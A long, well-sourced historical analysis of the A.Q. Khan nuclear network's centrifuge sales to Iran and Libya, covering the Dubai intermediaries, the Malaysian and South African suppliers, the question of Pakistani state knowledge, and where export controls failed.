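Tahir gave the Malaysian police the most vivid account of the next sale while they were investigating him over the parts for Libya. According to a February 2004 report by the Inspector General of Police, Tahir said Khan asked him in 1994 or 1995 to send two containers of used centrifuge units from Pakistan to Iran. Tahir arranged their transshipment at Dubai, on a merchant ship owned by a company in Iran. The Iranian side paid about $3 million in cash, in UAE dirhams. The money arrived in two briefcases and went into an apartment that Khan stayed in when he visited Dubai.

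Iran's account begins earlier, in 1993, when it says the network approached an Iranian company. It says the offer came to the attention of the head of the state budget organisation, and the atomic energy organisation then took it up. The IAEA could not confirm that the sellers had made the first approach. Iran said it had no papers on the negotiations and that no detailed list of the containers' contents existed, given "the nature of the items and the deal".

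Iran did have shipping papers for two consignments, in 1994 and 1995, and they showed the first parts moving in January 1994. Iran had previously said that its representative first met the intermediary in October 1994, nine months later. When inspectors pointed this out, Iran consulted the representative's passport and reported two trips, in August and December 1993. The agency asked to see the original documents and by June 2005 had received no positive reply.

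Both accounts describe P-1 equipment reaching Iran by sea in the mid-1990s, and Tahir's two containers resemble Iran's two consignments, though they may not be the same shipments. By 2007 the IAEA had found that Iran's information on deliveries and technical meetings matched what some network members had told the agency. Physical evidence supports the claim that at least some of the machines were second-hand. In 2003 Iran told the agency that it had made its centrifuges itself. When inspectors found traces of highly enriched uranium on them, Iran said it had not produced the uranium and admitted that the parts were foreign. Samples from a centrifuge that the network had supplied to another country later tended to support a foreign origin for most of the traces.

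Other details don't fit so well. Iran acknowledged receiving parts for 500 machines, and the IAEA concluded that Libya had originally ordered most of the items in this deal. Used units from Kahuta can therefore have been only part of the delivery, unless Tahir was describing a separate one. Tahir told police that he became involved in Khan's trade in 1994 or 1995, but the IISS describes him as Khan's agent at the 1987 Dubai meeting. He was under investigation and had good reason to give a later date. The IISS also gives the figure of $3 million for both the 1987 purchase and a first payment in the 1990s. There may have been two similar payments, or one payment may have been given two dates.

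The police also argued in their report that the Malaysian factory was innocent, so they had a motive to stress the role of Dubai and of European middlemen, though it is hard to see why they would invent the briefcases. In a 2006 interview, Tahir told the IAEA that three complete P-2 machines had gone to Iran in 1997. He had no documents to support this, and in November 2007 the agency said it had no credible procurement information pointing to such a delivery.

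Iranian officials met the intermediaries up to ten times between 1996 and 1999 to complain about the quality of the parts and ask technical questions, according to the IAEA's earlier report, also titled *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2005). In early 2006 Iran insisted that it had never discussed the P-2 design with the intermediaries between 1995 and 2002. It gave inspectors a fuller account only after they went back with evidence from other people. In 2007 Iran said that the network had handed over a set of P-2 drawings in Dubai in 1996 to make up for the poor parts, and key members of the network confirmed it.

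Ordinary export checks had little chance of catching the containers. No manufacturer in a supplier country was selling anything, so no licensing office had an application to review. The goods left a state laboratory whose director answered to almost nobody, changed ships in a port with no law on centrifuge parts, and cleared customs in Iran, which had ordered them. The best chance to detect the trade came earlier, when suppliers sold Pakistan more components than it needed.

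### Tahir and SMB Group

Tahir's family firm, SMB Group, was a real business. Malaysian police date it to 1980. According to Dubai records reported by Taipei Times in February 2004, Tahir set up SMB Computer as a limited liability company in 1981. He held 49 per cent and an Emirati citizen held the other 51 per cent, as the law required. Tahir took over management when his father died in 1985, travelled to Pakistan and won contracts to sell air-conditioning equipment to Khan's laboratory. There he got to know Khan and, through him, the European middlemen who supplied centrifuge components. The IISS describes Farouq as the head of the firm and says the firm also sold computers to Khan.

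In a speech in February 2004, President Bush called SMB Computer a front for the network. Tahir's younger brother, who said he owned and managed the group, replied that it dealt only in legal computer sales and that Tahir had no ownership or management role. Nine days after the speech, the Malaysian police described Tahir as the group's managing director and joint owner. Staff at the headquarters were bewildered by the news. Their bewilderment may well have been sincere, because they would have spent most of their working day selling computers.

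A firm like this makes a good front because its stated business is real. SMB openly had Khan's laboratory as a customer, so trips to Pakistan and payments from there needed no explanation. The air-conditioning trade also involves motors, fans, pipes and control equipment, so crates of machinery on SMB's papers would not have surprised a customs officer. Nothing in the sources shows that SMB used its air-conditioning contracts to cover centrifuge parts.

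The buying companies in Europe hid the customer from the seller, but in the sale to Iran both parties knew each other, and the Dubai firm's contacts hid the transaction from everyone else. A supplier's know-your-customer check would never have reached the sale. Only the firm's bank, its shipping agent and the port could have noticed something, and the use of cash ruled out the bank.

The ownership register would not have helped much either. Henderson (2010), in *Dubai: On the Front Line of U.S. Iran Policy*, writes that SMB was named after a local sponsor, an official in the emirate's immigration department, who also sponsored a second trading company. A European document from the 1980s listed that second company among the addresses that Pakistan's nuclear programme used for supplies. Foreign traders needed a local partner, so the connection is not evidence that the sponsor knew about the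 goods. The document does show that some European officials had Dubai addresses on file at about the time the Iranians came there to buy.

### What Dubai offered

Dubai's economy depends on re-exporting, or importing goods to sell them abroad. Iran is the main destination for re-exports from the Emirates, and its port of Bandar Abbas is only about a hundred miles away across the Gulf, so two containers bound for Iran were an ordinary sight. Dubai has a modern container port at Jebel Ali and a harbour on Dubai Creek for dhows, the traditional small cargo vessels. Henderson found customs supervision at the dhow harbour "currently nonexistent" as late as 2010.

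The Jebel Ali free zone is next to the container port. Gary Milhollin and Kelly Motz of the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control counted 264 Iranian firms there and 44 from countries such as Syria and North Korea (*Nukes 'R' Us*, The New York Times, 2004). They quote the customs agency's boast that traders could send goods through Dubai "without any hassles". In the 2007 speech *Understanding Clandestine Nuclear Procurement Networks*, Fitzpatrick, the editor of the IISS dossier, quotes an Iranian official as saying that "you can get anything you need from Dubai".

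It is harder to tell when company secrecy began in Dubai. MERIP's *The Secret Lives of UAE Shell Companies* (2019) found that the Jebel Ali zone had more than 7,000 companies and did not require them to disclose their directors or shareholders to the public. Carnegie Endowment's *Dubai's Role in Facilitating Corruption and Global Illicit Financial Flows* (2020) describes about thirty free zones with minimal oversight. Both describe a much larger Dubai than the one Tahir worked in, so they are weak evidence about 1987. SMB Computer did not depend on such secrecy, because reporters could look up its shareholders in the government's records.

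The United Arab Emirates had no national export-control law until 2007, so even a customs officer who opened one of the containers and guessed what it held would have had little to enforce.

### Weak law, trade links or personal ties

Weak law alone cannot explain why the network chose Dubai, because weak law was so common. In 1987 the supplier states had no shared list of dual-use goods, and twenty years later Fitzpatrick was still complaining that many countries lacked laws on nuclear-related trade. The network could have found a permissive port almost anywhere, but the others lacked Dubai's traffic with Iran.

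An earlier case supports the trade explanation. In 1982 Alfred Hempel, a German exporter, sent 70 tons of heavy water, which some reactors use, from China to Dubai, according to Milhollin and Motz. Someone changed the shipping labels there, and 60 tons went on to India and 10 to Argentina. Hempel died in 1989 without a conviction. His goods and customers were different from Khan's, but he chose the same port five years before the Iranian meeting, so Dubai evidently appealed to smugglers in general.

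The political scientist Justin Hastings offered a different explanation in a 2012 article on the geography of the network, arguing that the routes depended on whether the organisers could use a state's resources. When Khan bought for Pakistan, he had embassies, diplomatic bags and government aircraft, and goods could travel straight home. When he sold to Libya, he had to rely on commercial shipping he did not control, and the routes became longer and passed through a few hubs. Stephanie Lieggi summarises and disputes this argument in *Technology, not Geography, Drives Current Nuclear Trafficking Decision Making*.

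For the sale to Iran, Khan could take centrifuges from a state laboratory but apparently had no state transport to send them on. Pakistan borders Iran, so geography alone did not require a stop in Dubai. The detour makes sense if Khan could not ship openly from one government to the other. The contrast with North Korea supports this explanation, since the centrifuges sent there probably travelled at least partly on Pakistani military or chartered aircraft under cover of an authorised arms trade. This fits Hastings's argument rather well.

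Lieggi replies that the technology being bought and commercial convenience predict routes better. Pakistani brokers kept using Dubai and commercial carriers after Khan's network collapsed, even though they were buying for a state, and diplomatic bags cannot carry large equipment. Her argument is strong for predicting later cases, which is her main concern. It is a weaker objection to Hastings's reading of the 1994 shipment, because the organisers went out of their way to use a hub.

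Neither explanation accounts for the choice of firm. Fitzpatrick thinks personal connections were possibly Khan's most significant contribution to the methods of the trade, and Tahir's history supports this. His family was in Dubai years before there was anything to sell to Iran, and he met Khan through the air-conditioning business. Once Khan had a trusted agent, an apartment and regular business in the city, moving elsewhere would have been inconvenient. By 1990 Dubai was part of the sales pitch. An intermediary offering Khan's services to Iraq promised to route materials through a company Khan owned in Dubai. The likeliest order of events is that trade made Dubai useful, Tahir's presence turned it into a base, and the absence of a law allowed them to stay. This account rests on one network and a handful of shipments, so it is weak evidence for a general rule about hubs.

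### What Pakistan's government knew

General Pervez Musharraf, Pakistan's president when the network came to light, denied that his government had any part in it. He said the nuclear scientists had worked with complete autonomy because secrecy required it. Paul Leventhal of the Nuclear Control Institute, an American campaign group, replied that it "borders on the incredible" that the military leadership did not know. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nonproliferation: The Pakistan Network* (2005) reports both statements. Clary, writing for the Acronym Institute in 2004, pointed out that either Pakistan's governments had known and were poor guardians of nuclear technology, or they had not known and the technology had escaped state control altogether.

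Pakistan's leaders knew that Iran was interested. According to the IISS, Iran approached the government through official channels in the mid-1980s, and President Zia ul-Haq told his programme managers to "play around" with the Iranians but give them nothing substantial. The two countries' atomic energy commissions signed a civil cooperation agreement in 1987, which gave their scientists a legitimate reason to meet. After Zia's death in 1988, the new army chief, General Mirza Aslam Beg, argued openly for an alliance with Iran. Robert Oakley, then an American ambassador, and Henry Rowen, then at the US Defense Department, say Beg threatened to transfer nuclear technology to Iran if Washington cut off arms sales. Beg denies authorising any transfer.

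Beg and Benazir Bhutto, who was prime minister from 1988 to 1990, have each implicated the other in the dealings with Iran. Two unnamed former officials said that Iran's president asked Bhutto in 1989 to consent to a deal Beg had begun, and that she refused. Beg said that the Iranians made their $4 billion proposal to her. Several sources also describe a 1991 agreement to trade nuclear technology for oil. Oakley said that the next prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, told the Iranians Pakistan would not carry it out. Nearly all of these accounts come from people with reputations to protect, speaking years later.

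The IISS found no evidence of a clear directive to supply Iran, and the main deliveries came after Beg had left office. The payment also looks wrong for a state sale. Governments that had talked about billions would hardly have settled for $3 million in two briefcases, left in the seller's guesthouse. This evidence makes it more likely that the 1994 shipment was Khan's own business, protected by people who had stopped asking him questions, though it does not rule out that officials knew and did nothing, or took a share. Fitzpatrick puts the Pakistani state's involvement on a spectrum, from full authorisation of Khan's purchases for Kahuta to the almost wholly private sales to Libya. The Iranian sale probably belongs nearer the Libyan end.

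Others suspect more. *Closure of the Pakistan-Based A.Q. Khan Network Case*, from an Indian defence institute, argues that Pakistan's decision to end its inquiry kept the complicity of state agencies hidden. An institute in a country that is Pakistan's rival might be expected to say so, but American legislators made much the same complaint. At a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing, published as *A.Q. Khan's Nuclear Wal-Mart* (2007), Gary Ackerman, who chaired it, objected that the Bush administration had repeatedly declined to press for direct access to Khan.

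Only Pakistan's military had questioned Khan by then, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Pakistani scientist A.Q. Khan aided Iran*. Pakistan said it had shared its findings with the American and international authorities. Shireen Mazari, who ran a government-funded institute in Islamabad, argued that Pakistan had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, had broken no international law and had cooperated voluntarily. That may describe Pakistan's legal position fairly, but it left inspectors to piece together the Iranian sale from the accounts of a buyer who kept changing his story and a middleman who was under investigation.

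## Libya's order for a complete enrichment plant, 1997 to 2003

Khan first offered centrifuge technology to Libya in January 1984, thirteen years before the meeting that led to his largest sale. The Libyan official who heard the offer thought his country lacked the engineers and industry to use it, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), a review of Libya's past programme. The two sides agreed a deal in meetings between 1989 and 1991, and some drawings and parts arrived in January 1991. A UN embargo the next year left much of the rest in storage in Dubai, where Iranian scientists later took some of it. Libya left these contacts out of the history it gave inspectors in December 2003, and the inspectors learned of them only in 2007, from members of the network.

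Libya renewed contact with the network in 1995, and its representatives met Khan in Istanbul in 1997. The Royal Malaysia Police's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police* (2004) includes an account of the meeting by Tahir, who was there. He said that Mohamad Matuq Mohamad, the head of Libya's nuclear programme, and a man he knew only as Karim asked Khan for centrifuges. More meetings followed in Casablanca and Dubai until 2002. In 1997 Libya received 20 assembled P-1 machines and parts for 200 more. Its engineers had one machine working by October 2000 and then started linking others into small groups, but they had not finished any group by April 2002, when Libya moved the equipment for security reasons.

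The much larger order was for the P-2. The IAEA dates it to some time after September 2000, when Libya received two sample machines, one of them without the coating it needed to handle uranium gas. Libya asked for 5,000 machines, later raised to 10,000, and the pumps, pipework and power supplies for a whole plant. The centrifuges alone required about a million parts. *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2006) dates the order to the late 1990s, and in 1999 the network was already looking for someone to make the pipework. Libya probably agreed to buy a plant before it settled the number of machines.

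The price is usually given as $100 million, but sources use the figure for different things. Breivik and Toft report that the American government said the deal earned Khan that much. The Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network* gives it as the value of everything the network sold Libya over ten years. *Briton accused of helping Libya build N bomb*, the Pakistani newspaper Dawn's report on a German trial, gives it as the price of a kit that Libya was still buying. Libya gave the IAEA detailed information about its payments, but the agency's review contains no total. The figure is a rough guide to the size of the whole programme, and does not show how much Libya had paid when deliveries stopped.

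For that money the network promised a plant ready to run, with technical help afterwards. Governments, or large companies with government backing, normally supply such plants. Albright and Hinderstein estimated in 2005 that Libya could have assembled the plant in four or five years. In late 2001 or early 2002 the network also supplied nuclear weapon design documents, though the IAEA found no sign that Libya had worked on a weapon.

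### How the network divided the work

The IAEA traced equipment for the order to thirteen countries: Germany, Italy, Japan, Liechtenstein, Malaysia, Pakistan, Singapore, South Africa, South Korea, Spain, Switzerland, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. Most of the suppliers' names come from Tahir, who was under investigation and had reason to spread the blame, so the roles he attributed to people remain allegations unless a court has confirmed them. The evidence about the goods is stronger, because inspectors examined what had reached Libya.

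| Source | Goods | Supplier | How far they got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | First P-1 machines, two sample P-2s and, by Tahir's account, uranium gas | Khan's laboratory | Reached Libya from 1997 |
| Malaysia | Casings and other fixed aluminium parts | Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE), on Tahir's order | Four consignments to Dubai; Italy held some of the parts in October 2003 |
| Turkey | Motors, power supplies, aluminium castings | Local workshops; Tahir named Gunas Jireh and Selim Alguadis | At least two consignments reached Libya, by Tahir's account |
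| South Africa | Pipework to feed in gas and draw it off | Tradefin Engineering | Never left the factory |
| Switzerland | Valves, other parts and materials | Friedrich Tinner, an engineer, according to Tahir | Sent through Dubai |
| Spain and Italy | Lathe, furnace and other workshop machinery | Peter Griffin, according to Tahir; he denies it | Much of it reached Libya |
| No supplier found | Spinning steel cylinders | Tradefin tried and failed | None delivered |

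Libya discussed buying 20 tonnes of uranium gas but received about two, in three cylinders, in 2000 and 2001. Tahir said Khan told him the gas was flown from Pakistan. American intelligence attributed the gas to North Korea because of chemical traces on the outside of a cask, but critics replied that the traces showed only where the cask had been. The IAEA worked out the cylinders' route but found no match between impurities in the gas and its historical records.

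The work was divided among workshops largely because their skills differed. The Royal Malaysia Police said the middlemen also used suppliers in several countries to obscure where the parts came from. A licensing officer in Turkey could at most have seen motors and power supplies going to Dubai, and one in Spain a lathe going there. Neither would normally have seen the other's file, because members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group did not tell each other which exports they had approved.

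The workshops also bought their metal, machinery and smaller parts abroad, where officials saw only an engineering company ordering materials. Some orders stayed just under the quantities that triggered export controls, according to Breivik and Toft. Two South Korean firms supplied equipment for making centrifuges, and Breivik and Toft thought probably only one of them had any idea of its purpose.

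When a batch was ready, the workshop sent it to Dubai under a false end-user certificate, and the network repacked it there for Libya. In August 2003, five containers from Malaysia were relabeled "used machinery" in Dubai before they went on to the ship BBC China, according to OODA Loop's *A Tale of Nuclear Proliferation*, a digest of a news report. The certificate showed the exporting government a plausible user in a busy trading city. The United Arab Emirates had no export-control law, so nobody there had to examine the cargo before it left for Libya. An embassy official could have visited the declared user in Dubai and asked to see the parts in use, but neither the police nor the IAEA mentions anyone doing so.

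The Turkish workshops assembled motors and power supplies from parts imported from Europe and elsewhere, according to a study by an American research institute that Dawn summarised. Tahir said Jireh, a former Siemens employee, had supplied castings and a "dynamo" at Khan's request. Tahir also said he had considered making centrifuge parts with Jireh in Turkey in 2001, before he turned to Malaysia. Alguadis, an engineer who had reportedly known Khan since the 1980s, allegedly supplied electrical cabinets and voltage regulators. Jireh died in 2004 before anyone investigated him, and Alguadis was still under investigation in early 2007, according to Breivik and Toft.

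According to Tahir, Jireh's consignment was on the BBC China when Italian officers searched the ship, and it went on to Libya untouched. Two weeks later Tahir forwarded Alguadis's cabinets through Dubai, and they also arrived. The Malaysian police thought this suspicious, but a simpler explanation is that the searchers had information about crates from Malaysia and none about crates from Turkey.

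The network never delivered the spinning cylinders, the parts governments had watched most closely since the Dutch tube exports of the 1970s. Tradefin could not get the special steel in South Africa. Export controls were probably part of the reason, but the cylinders are also among the hardest parts to make, and the network might have struggled to find a capable workshop even without controls.

### Machine Shop 1001 and Gulf Technical Industries

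Libya also ordered a workshop, which the network called Machine Shop 1001. Tahir said it was meant to make the components Libya could not get abroad. Albright and Hinderstein describe a different original plan, in which the workshop would make spare and additional centrifuges after the first 10,000 had arrived. It could also have made whatever the network failed to supply. Libya acquired the workshop in late 2001, a year before P-2 components began to arrive in large numbers. Once it was running, Libya would still have had to import metal but far fewer recognisable parts, so customs officers would have had less to find.

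Most of the machine tools and furnaces came from or through Spain and Italy and travelled by way of Dubai. Some were not on the dual-use list but were still good enough, because the network supplied detailed instructions for making almost every part. An exporter who checked such a machine against the list could have correctly concluded that it needed no licence, so only a catch-all control could have covered the sale.

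Tahir told police that the middleman for the workshop was Peter Griffin, a British engineer with business interests in Dubai. Griffin's firm there, Gulf Technical Industries (GTI), was founded in 2000, and his son Paul later took over its management. According to Tahir, Griffin designed the workshop's layout, supplied a lathe in 2001 or 2002 and an Italian-made furnace, and twice arranged for seven or eight Libyan technicians to attend lathe courses in Spain.

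If that is right, the courses revealed the end user more clearly than any shipping document did. The papers for a lathe could name a company in Dubai, but the instructors would have met the people who would operate it. Spanish officials who handled the technicians' visas would have known their nationality and perhaps their host's name. But a visa office has no obvious reason to send such details to a licensing office, which may never have had a file on the lathe.

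In February 2004 both Griffins said that someone had framed them, according to OODA Loop (2004), which summarised a Guardian report. The Los Angeles Times reported that both men denied any dealings with Libya or with nuclear equipment.

British officials had known of Griffin for a long time. In 1979 the press linked his small trading company to an attempt to buy inverters for Pakistan, according to the Washington Institute's *Musharraf's Mess*, whose author had interviewed him. British authorities later investigated him over exports to Pakistan, according to Rediff's *UK businessman helped Libya bomb programme* (2004), citing The Times. Griffin has acknowledged selling Pakistan "all that could legally be sold" for two decades.

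In June 2003 British and French intelligence officers took computers from Griffin's home in France. British customs then spent four years on an inquiry that reached into a dozen countries and ended without a prosecution. "There's no bloody evidence, that's why," Griffin said in January 2008, in Dawn's *Inquiry against Khan network suspect dropped*. He also won damages over a London newspaper's allegation that Malaysia had found him guilty. A German prosecutor called him the network's machine-tool supplier, but did so at someone else's trial.

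The documents that mention GTI are inconclusive. According to the South African newspaper Mail & Guardian, the Malaysian company Scomi named GTI as the firm that had ordered the centrifuge parts. A delivery note from Scomi's factory, dated 1 August 2002, is addressed to GTI, but Urs Tinner, Friedrich Tinner's son and a consultant at the factory, had the goods sent to another Dubai company, Desert Electrical Equipment Factory. The Scomi factory's four recorded shipments from December 2002 went to a third company, Aryash Trading. The police also had a note from March 2001, allegedly signed by Griffin, that recommended machinery for the Scomi factory.

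These papers could mean that other people used GTI's name, which would fit the Griffins' denial, or that one buyer used several companies to make the shipments harder to trace. A company registered to trade in pumps and engines was at least a believable customer for machined metal parts, while an order from Tahir's computer business might have raised suspicion. It was stranger that a single order had three consignees in the same city, which anyone in the factory's shipping office could have noticed.

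### Tradefin and the eleven containers

The South African part of the order is better documented. Gerhard Wisser, a German engineer who ran Krisch Engineering near Johannesburg, pleaded guilty in 2007. Johan Meyer, the owner of Tradefin, gave evidence in return for having his charges dropped.

According to the charge sheet, as reported by the Mail & Guardian (2006), Wisser went to Dubai in July 1999 for technical talks with several people, including Gotthard Lerch, a German who had worked for the vacuum equipment maker Leybold Heraeus. Wisser told police about a dinner in Dubai late that year with Lerch and Tahir. Tahir asked whether Wisser's firm could make "certain pipe work systems" for an unnamed client, and said they were for a refinery in the Emirates. "I couldn't quite believe it, but left it at that," Wisser recalled. His firm no longer made piping, but Tahir offered Wisser, who was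 going through an expensive divorce, about a million dollars to find one that did.

Wisser chose Tradefin, in Vanderbijlpark, because he knew Meyer from South Africa's nuclear programme, where Meyer had worked on uranium enrichment in the 1980s. When Wisser took Meyer to Dubai, Tahir refused to see Meyer and told Wisser to pass on payment requests by telephone. Nobody told Meyer where the finished system would go. The drawings from Pakistan were so poor that Wisser had Daniel Geiges, a Swiss engineer at Krisch, improve them for Meyer.

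The engineers did not believe the refinery story for long. Meyer admitted in a sworn statement that he had known the system was for a nuclear plant. Wisser and Geiges first said they had thought it was for water purification, an explanation that a magistrate said lacked "the ring of truth". DW, the German broadcaster, reported that the two men soon saw from the drawings that the plant was for enrichment. Wisser maintained that until mid-2003 he thought the customer was Pakistan, but Geiges told the BBC that he had known the plant was for Libya. In his plea, Wisser acknowledged working with Khan, Tahir and Lerch, according to an American embassy cable in Scoop's *AQ Khan Trial*.

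In November 2000, Tradefin received a specialised lathe from GTI in Dubai. Meyer was supposed to use it to make the spinning cylinders, but he didn't have the right steel, so it stood idle for months. In December 2001 he sent it back to GTI on instructions, and American officials later found it in Libya. Customs papers would have shown a machine coming from a dealer and returning to the same dealer a year later, like a cancelled purchase or the end of a loan, and Libya's name did not need to appear on them.

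South African officials could have stopped the lathe without knowing about Libya. The first charge to which Wisser pleaded guilty was importing and exporting the lathe, which the official record calls a flow-forming machine, according to the South African Council for the Non-Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction (2007). He also admitted making the pipework for Libya and attempting to export it. South African law therefore covered the machine itself, and a proper classification check should have caught it both when it entered the country and when it left.

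By May 2003 the pipework stood two storeys high in an open part of the factory, where any visitor could see it. The Los Angeles Times reported that it was designed for 1,000 centrifuges and could have produced enough material for several bombs a year. That estimate seems too high. If 10,000 machines could supply about ten weapons a year, 1,000 would supply about one, which fits the 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year that Geiges mentioned. It is unclear why Tradefin built for 1,000 machines when Libya had ordered 10,000, but the design may date from an earlier, smaller plan.

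That month two men who said they were Egyptians spent a week testing the system. Meyer gave them a list of questions, including who would receive it, but got no answers. Soon afterwards another payment reached his South African bank account. Wisser told German police that an alarmed Meyer had said the money came from Libya, but Meyer's lawyer said Meyer never knew the destination. If Wisser was right, staff at Meyer's bank could have seen the customer's country on a transfer before customs officers saw it on a shipping form.

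Tradefin's workers took the system apart and packed it into eleven containers, in the order someone would open them to rebuild it, but shipping instructions never came. In December 2003, after the seizure of the BBC China, the American government asked South Africa to look into Tradefin. The police found only the record of the lathe's arrival and return. Their questions frightened Wisser, who urged Meyer to melt down the steel and burn the drawings, but Meyer kept everything.

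Police raided the factory on 1 September 2004 and found the containers, five trunks of designs and other papers, and a video showing the inside of Khan's laboratory. The head of South Africa's counter-proliferation office estimated that the equipment weighed 200 tons and was worth about $33 million. It had been in the factory throughout the first inquiry. That inquiry had found a trade record for the lathe because the lathe had crossed a border, but the pipework had not crossed one and so had left no such record.

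### Which authority could have seen enough

Malaysian officials had the least evidence of what the parts were for. The police showed photographs of the seized casings and other parts to the country's nuclear licensing board. The board replied that the parts could fit many industrial or household devices, and that nobody could identify their use without seeing a significant part of the assembly. Malaysia had an interest in giving this answer, but it was reasonable for plain aluminium parts.

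Customs officers in Dubai were better placed to see that Libya was the buyer, because most of the goods passed through their port and the papers for the onward voyage had to get them to Libya. The officers would have seen crates from Turkey, Malaysia and Europe leaving for the same country, but they had no export-control law to enforce. They would also have needed an exporting government to tell them what the crates held before they could recognise a centrifuge plant, and that government did not know the crates were being sent on.

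Comparing shipping papers might also have helped. GTI's name was on South African records of the lathe in 2000 and 2001 and on the Malaysian delivery note of 2002, and British officials already knew the Griffin name from the inquiries about Pakistan. But no organization was responsible for combining these records, and Malaysia was outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group. It is also normal for a Dubai trader to appear in two countries' papers, so the comparison would have given officials a reason to ask questions, but not proof.

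American and British intelligence could combine information from several countries. David Albright told reporters that Libya's purchases were "a major intelligence failure and a major failure of export controls", according to the business news site Zawya (2004), but his remark about intelligence was probably too harsh. Albright and Hinderstein wrote a year later that American intelligence had at least partly penetrated the network by 2000, and the CIA had a source of information inside the Malaysian factory by August 2003. But American intelligence still had gaps in its knowledge. Tahir told Malaysian police that Lerch had tried and failed to get pipes from South Africa, but their report does not mention Tradefin, which American investigators seem to have found through the lathe in Libya.

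Officials also disagreed about whether to act on what they knew. In the Los Angeles Times' *A High-Risk Nuclear Stakeout*, John Wolf, then an American assistant secretary of state, called the Khan case a textbook example of government "doing things right", while George Perkovich of the Carnegie Endowment said, "I don't see what was gained by waiting." Waiting helped the agencies identify the ship and its cargo, but licensing offices and police forces went on judging the network's orders without the warning that would have made a catch-all control useful. Albright and Hinderstein found that even after the arrests, some prosecutors did not know what investigators abroad had learned about citizens of the prosecutors' own countries.

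South Africa had the best chance of stopping its share of the order by itself. It had the necessary laws, and its nuclear programme had employed Meyer and bought from Wisser's company, so officials knew what both men could do. In the 1980s, Germany had withdrawn the export rights of another company Wisser owned after learning that the company was sending nuclear-related components to South Africa. Wisser later admitted making three autoclaves, which are heated pressure vessels, for Pakistan's weapons programme in 1994 and 1995, and forging order forms for vacuum equipment. Those offences came to light only with the Libyan case. But the German record was available when the lathe arrived in 2000, and it should have been enough to send an inspector to the factory, where the pipework was in plain view.

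## The factory in Malaysia, 2001 to 2003

On 10 November 2003 CIA and MI6 officers visited the head of the Malaysian police Special Branch and told him that centrifuge parts seized on their way to Libya had come in wooden boxes with the logo of Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE), a Malaysian company with a small factory in Shah Alam, near Kuala Lumpur. On 20 February 2004 Malaysia's Inspector General of Police published the results of an investigation, which are probably the fullest public account of any single purchase by the network.

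The police had SCOPE's shipping papers and spoke to its staff. But according to OODA Loop's *Pakistani Said to Have Given Libya Uranium*, most of their account comes from interrogating Tahir, who placed the order. The Institute for Science and International Security, which Albright heads, obtained hundreds of documents from the factory's metal supplier. The few it released in *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles* (2010) contradict the police on several points.

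### A factory built around one order

SCOPE began as Prisma Wibawa, a company with no workshop. On 4 December 2001 it became a subsidiary of Scomi Group, a listed oil and gas services company, and at about the same time it equipped a factory. Tahir proposed that SCOPE make components for the oil and gas trade, for shipment to Dubai. He placed a single order for 14 types of aluminium part, worth about 13 million ringgit ($3.4 million).

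The police described SCOPE as a general engineering firm with about 30 permanent staff and orders from a number of companies. But Dawn's *Malaysia to investigate N-related supply* (2004) reported, after a press tour of the factory that February, that SCOPE had set it up specifically for the Dubai order, which made up 80 per cent of its first-year turnover. With new machines to pay for and few other customers, SCOPE would have found it harder than a workshop with many customers to turn away a buyer who wouldn't answer questions.

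The buyers also helped plan the factory. The March 2001 note that Peter Griffin allegedly signed recommended a model of machining centre that SCOPE later installed. SCOPE became a Scomi subsidiary nine months after the note. Tahir told the police that he recommended Urs Tinner as consultant because Griffin had proved unsuitable.

Tinner became SCOPE's full-time technical consultant in April 2002. He imported and installed lathes and machining centres from Britain and France, buying them through his father, Friedrich, and his brother Marco's Swiss company, Traco. Anyone who handled the invoices could have noticed that his family was supplying the equipment, but that alone would have suggested favouritism rather than a weapons programme.

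The police list of machines omits two precision measuring machines that SCOPE bought from the Japanese company Mitutoyo. Mitutoyo sent them in 2001 through its Singapore subsidiary, according to Toki and Lieggi (2008). Tahir sent them on to Libya through Dubai between December 2001 and December 2002, and IAEA inspectors found them in Libya. Mitutoyo had avoided Japan's licensing requirement by using software that made its machines appear less accurate than they were. In 2007 a court convicted four former Mitutoyo executives and suspended their sentences.

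Malaysiakini's *Japan's nuclear trail leads to Malaysia*, which relied on Japanese press reports, added that Mitutoyo engineers had taught SCOPE's staff to use the machine. If so, at least one of the machines was probably in the factory for a time, and the people trained on it would have noticed when it left. An oil and gas order would not explain sending a new factory's measuring equipment to the customer. The police did not mention the machines, so it is not known what the staff were told.

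### Tinner and the drawings

Tinner took back his drawings each time the factory finished a component, and the staff accepted his explanation that he was protecting trade secrets. Many of them told the police that he also erased the technical drawings stored on the factory's computer. He left in October 2003, the same month Italian officers searched the BBC China, leaving behind a Swiss lathe from 1948 that nobody had ever used. He reportedly took his personnel file and the hard disk from the computer he used.

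Few machinists would have worried about the drawings, because workshops often handle designs they aren't allowed to keep. Erasing the files was stranger, since a factory normally wants a record in case the customer complains or orders more. Trade secrecy cannot explain the personnel file. But the last consignment had left in August, so this sign came too late to stop any of the shipments.

Tinner may have removed his traces to protect his relationship with the CIA as well as the network. Swiss prosecutors date the formal relationship to 2003, according to the Institute for Science and International Security. The family's work for Libya was "all but invisible to authorities for many years", according to *A Case Study of Illicit Transfer of Nuclear and Nuclear-Related Technology* (Albright, 2023), which is based on records from the successful Swiss prosecution of three family members.

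### Aluminium through Singapore

SCOPE bought 300 tonnes of aluminium, about ten tonnes for each permanent employee, from Bikar Metal Asia, a Singapore subsidiary of the German metal trader Bikar Metalle. The police wrote that the metal came as round bars and tubes in two grades that no government controlled, so Tinner's recommendation to buy it aroused no suspicion.

Bikar's managers gave a similar account in AFP's *German firm linked to Libyan nuclear program denies wrongdoing* (2004). Konstantin Bikar, who ran the parent company, said the alloys were not restricted and that nobody had told his companies of any nuclear use. Thorsten Heise, who managed the Singapore company, said SCOPE had never disclosed the end use and that such alloys went mainly to the optical, computer and car industries.

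The published invoices complicate this account because much of the metal arrived as preforms, tubes or rods already partly machined towards the size of the finished part. Unlike a dealer in plain bar, who learns little about what the customer will make, a dealer in preforms learns the rough size of each part and how many the customer wants.

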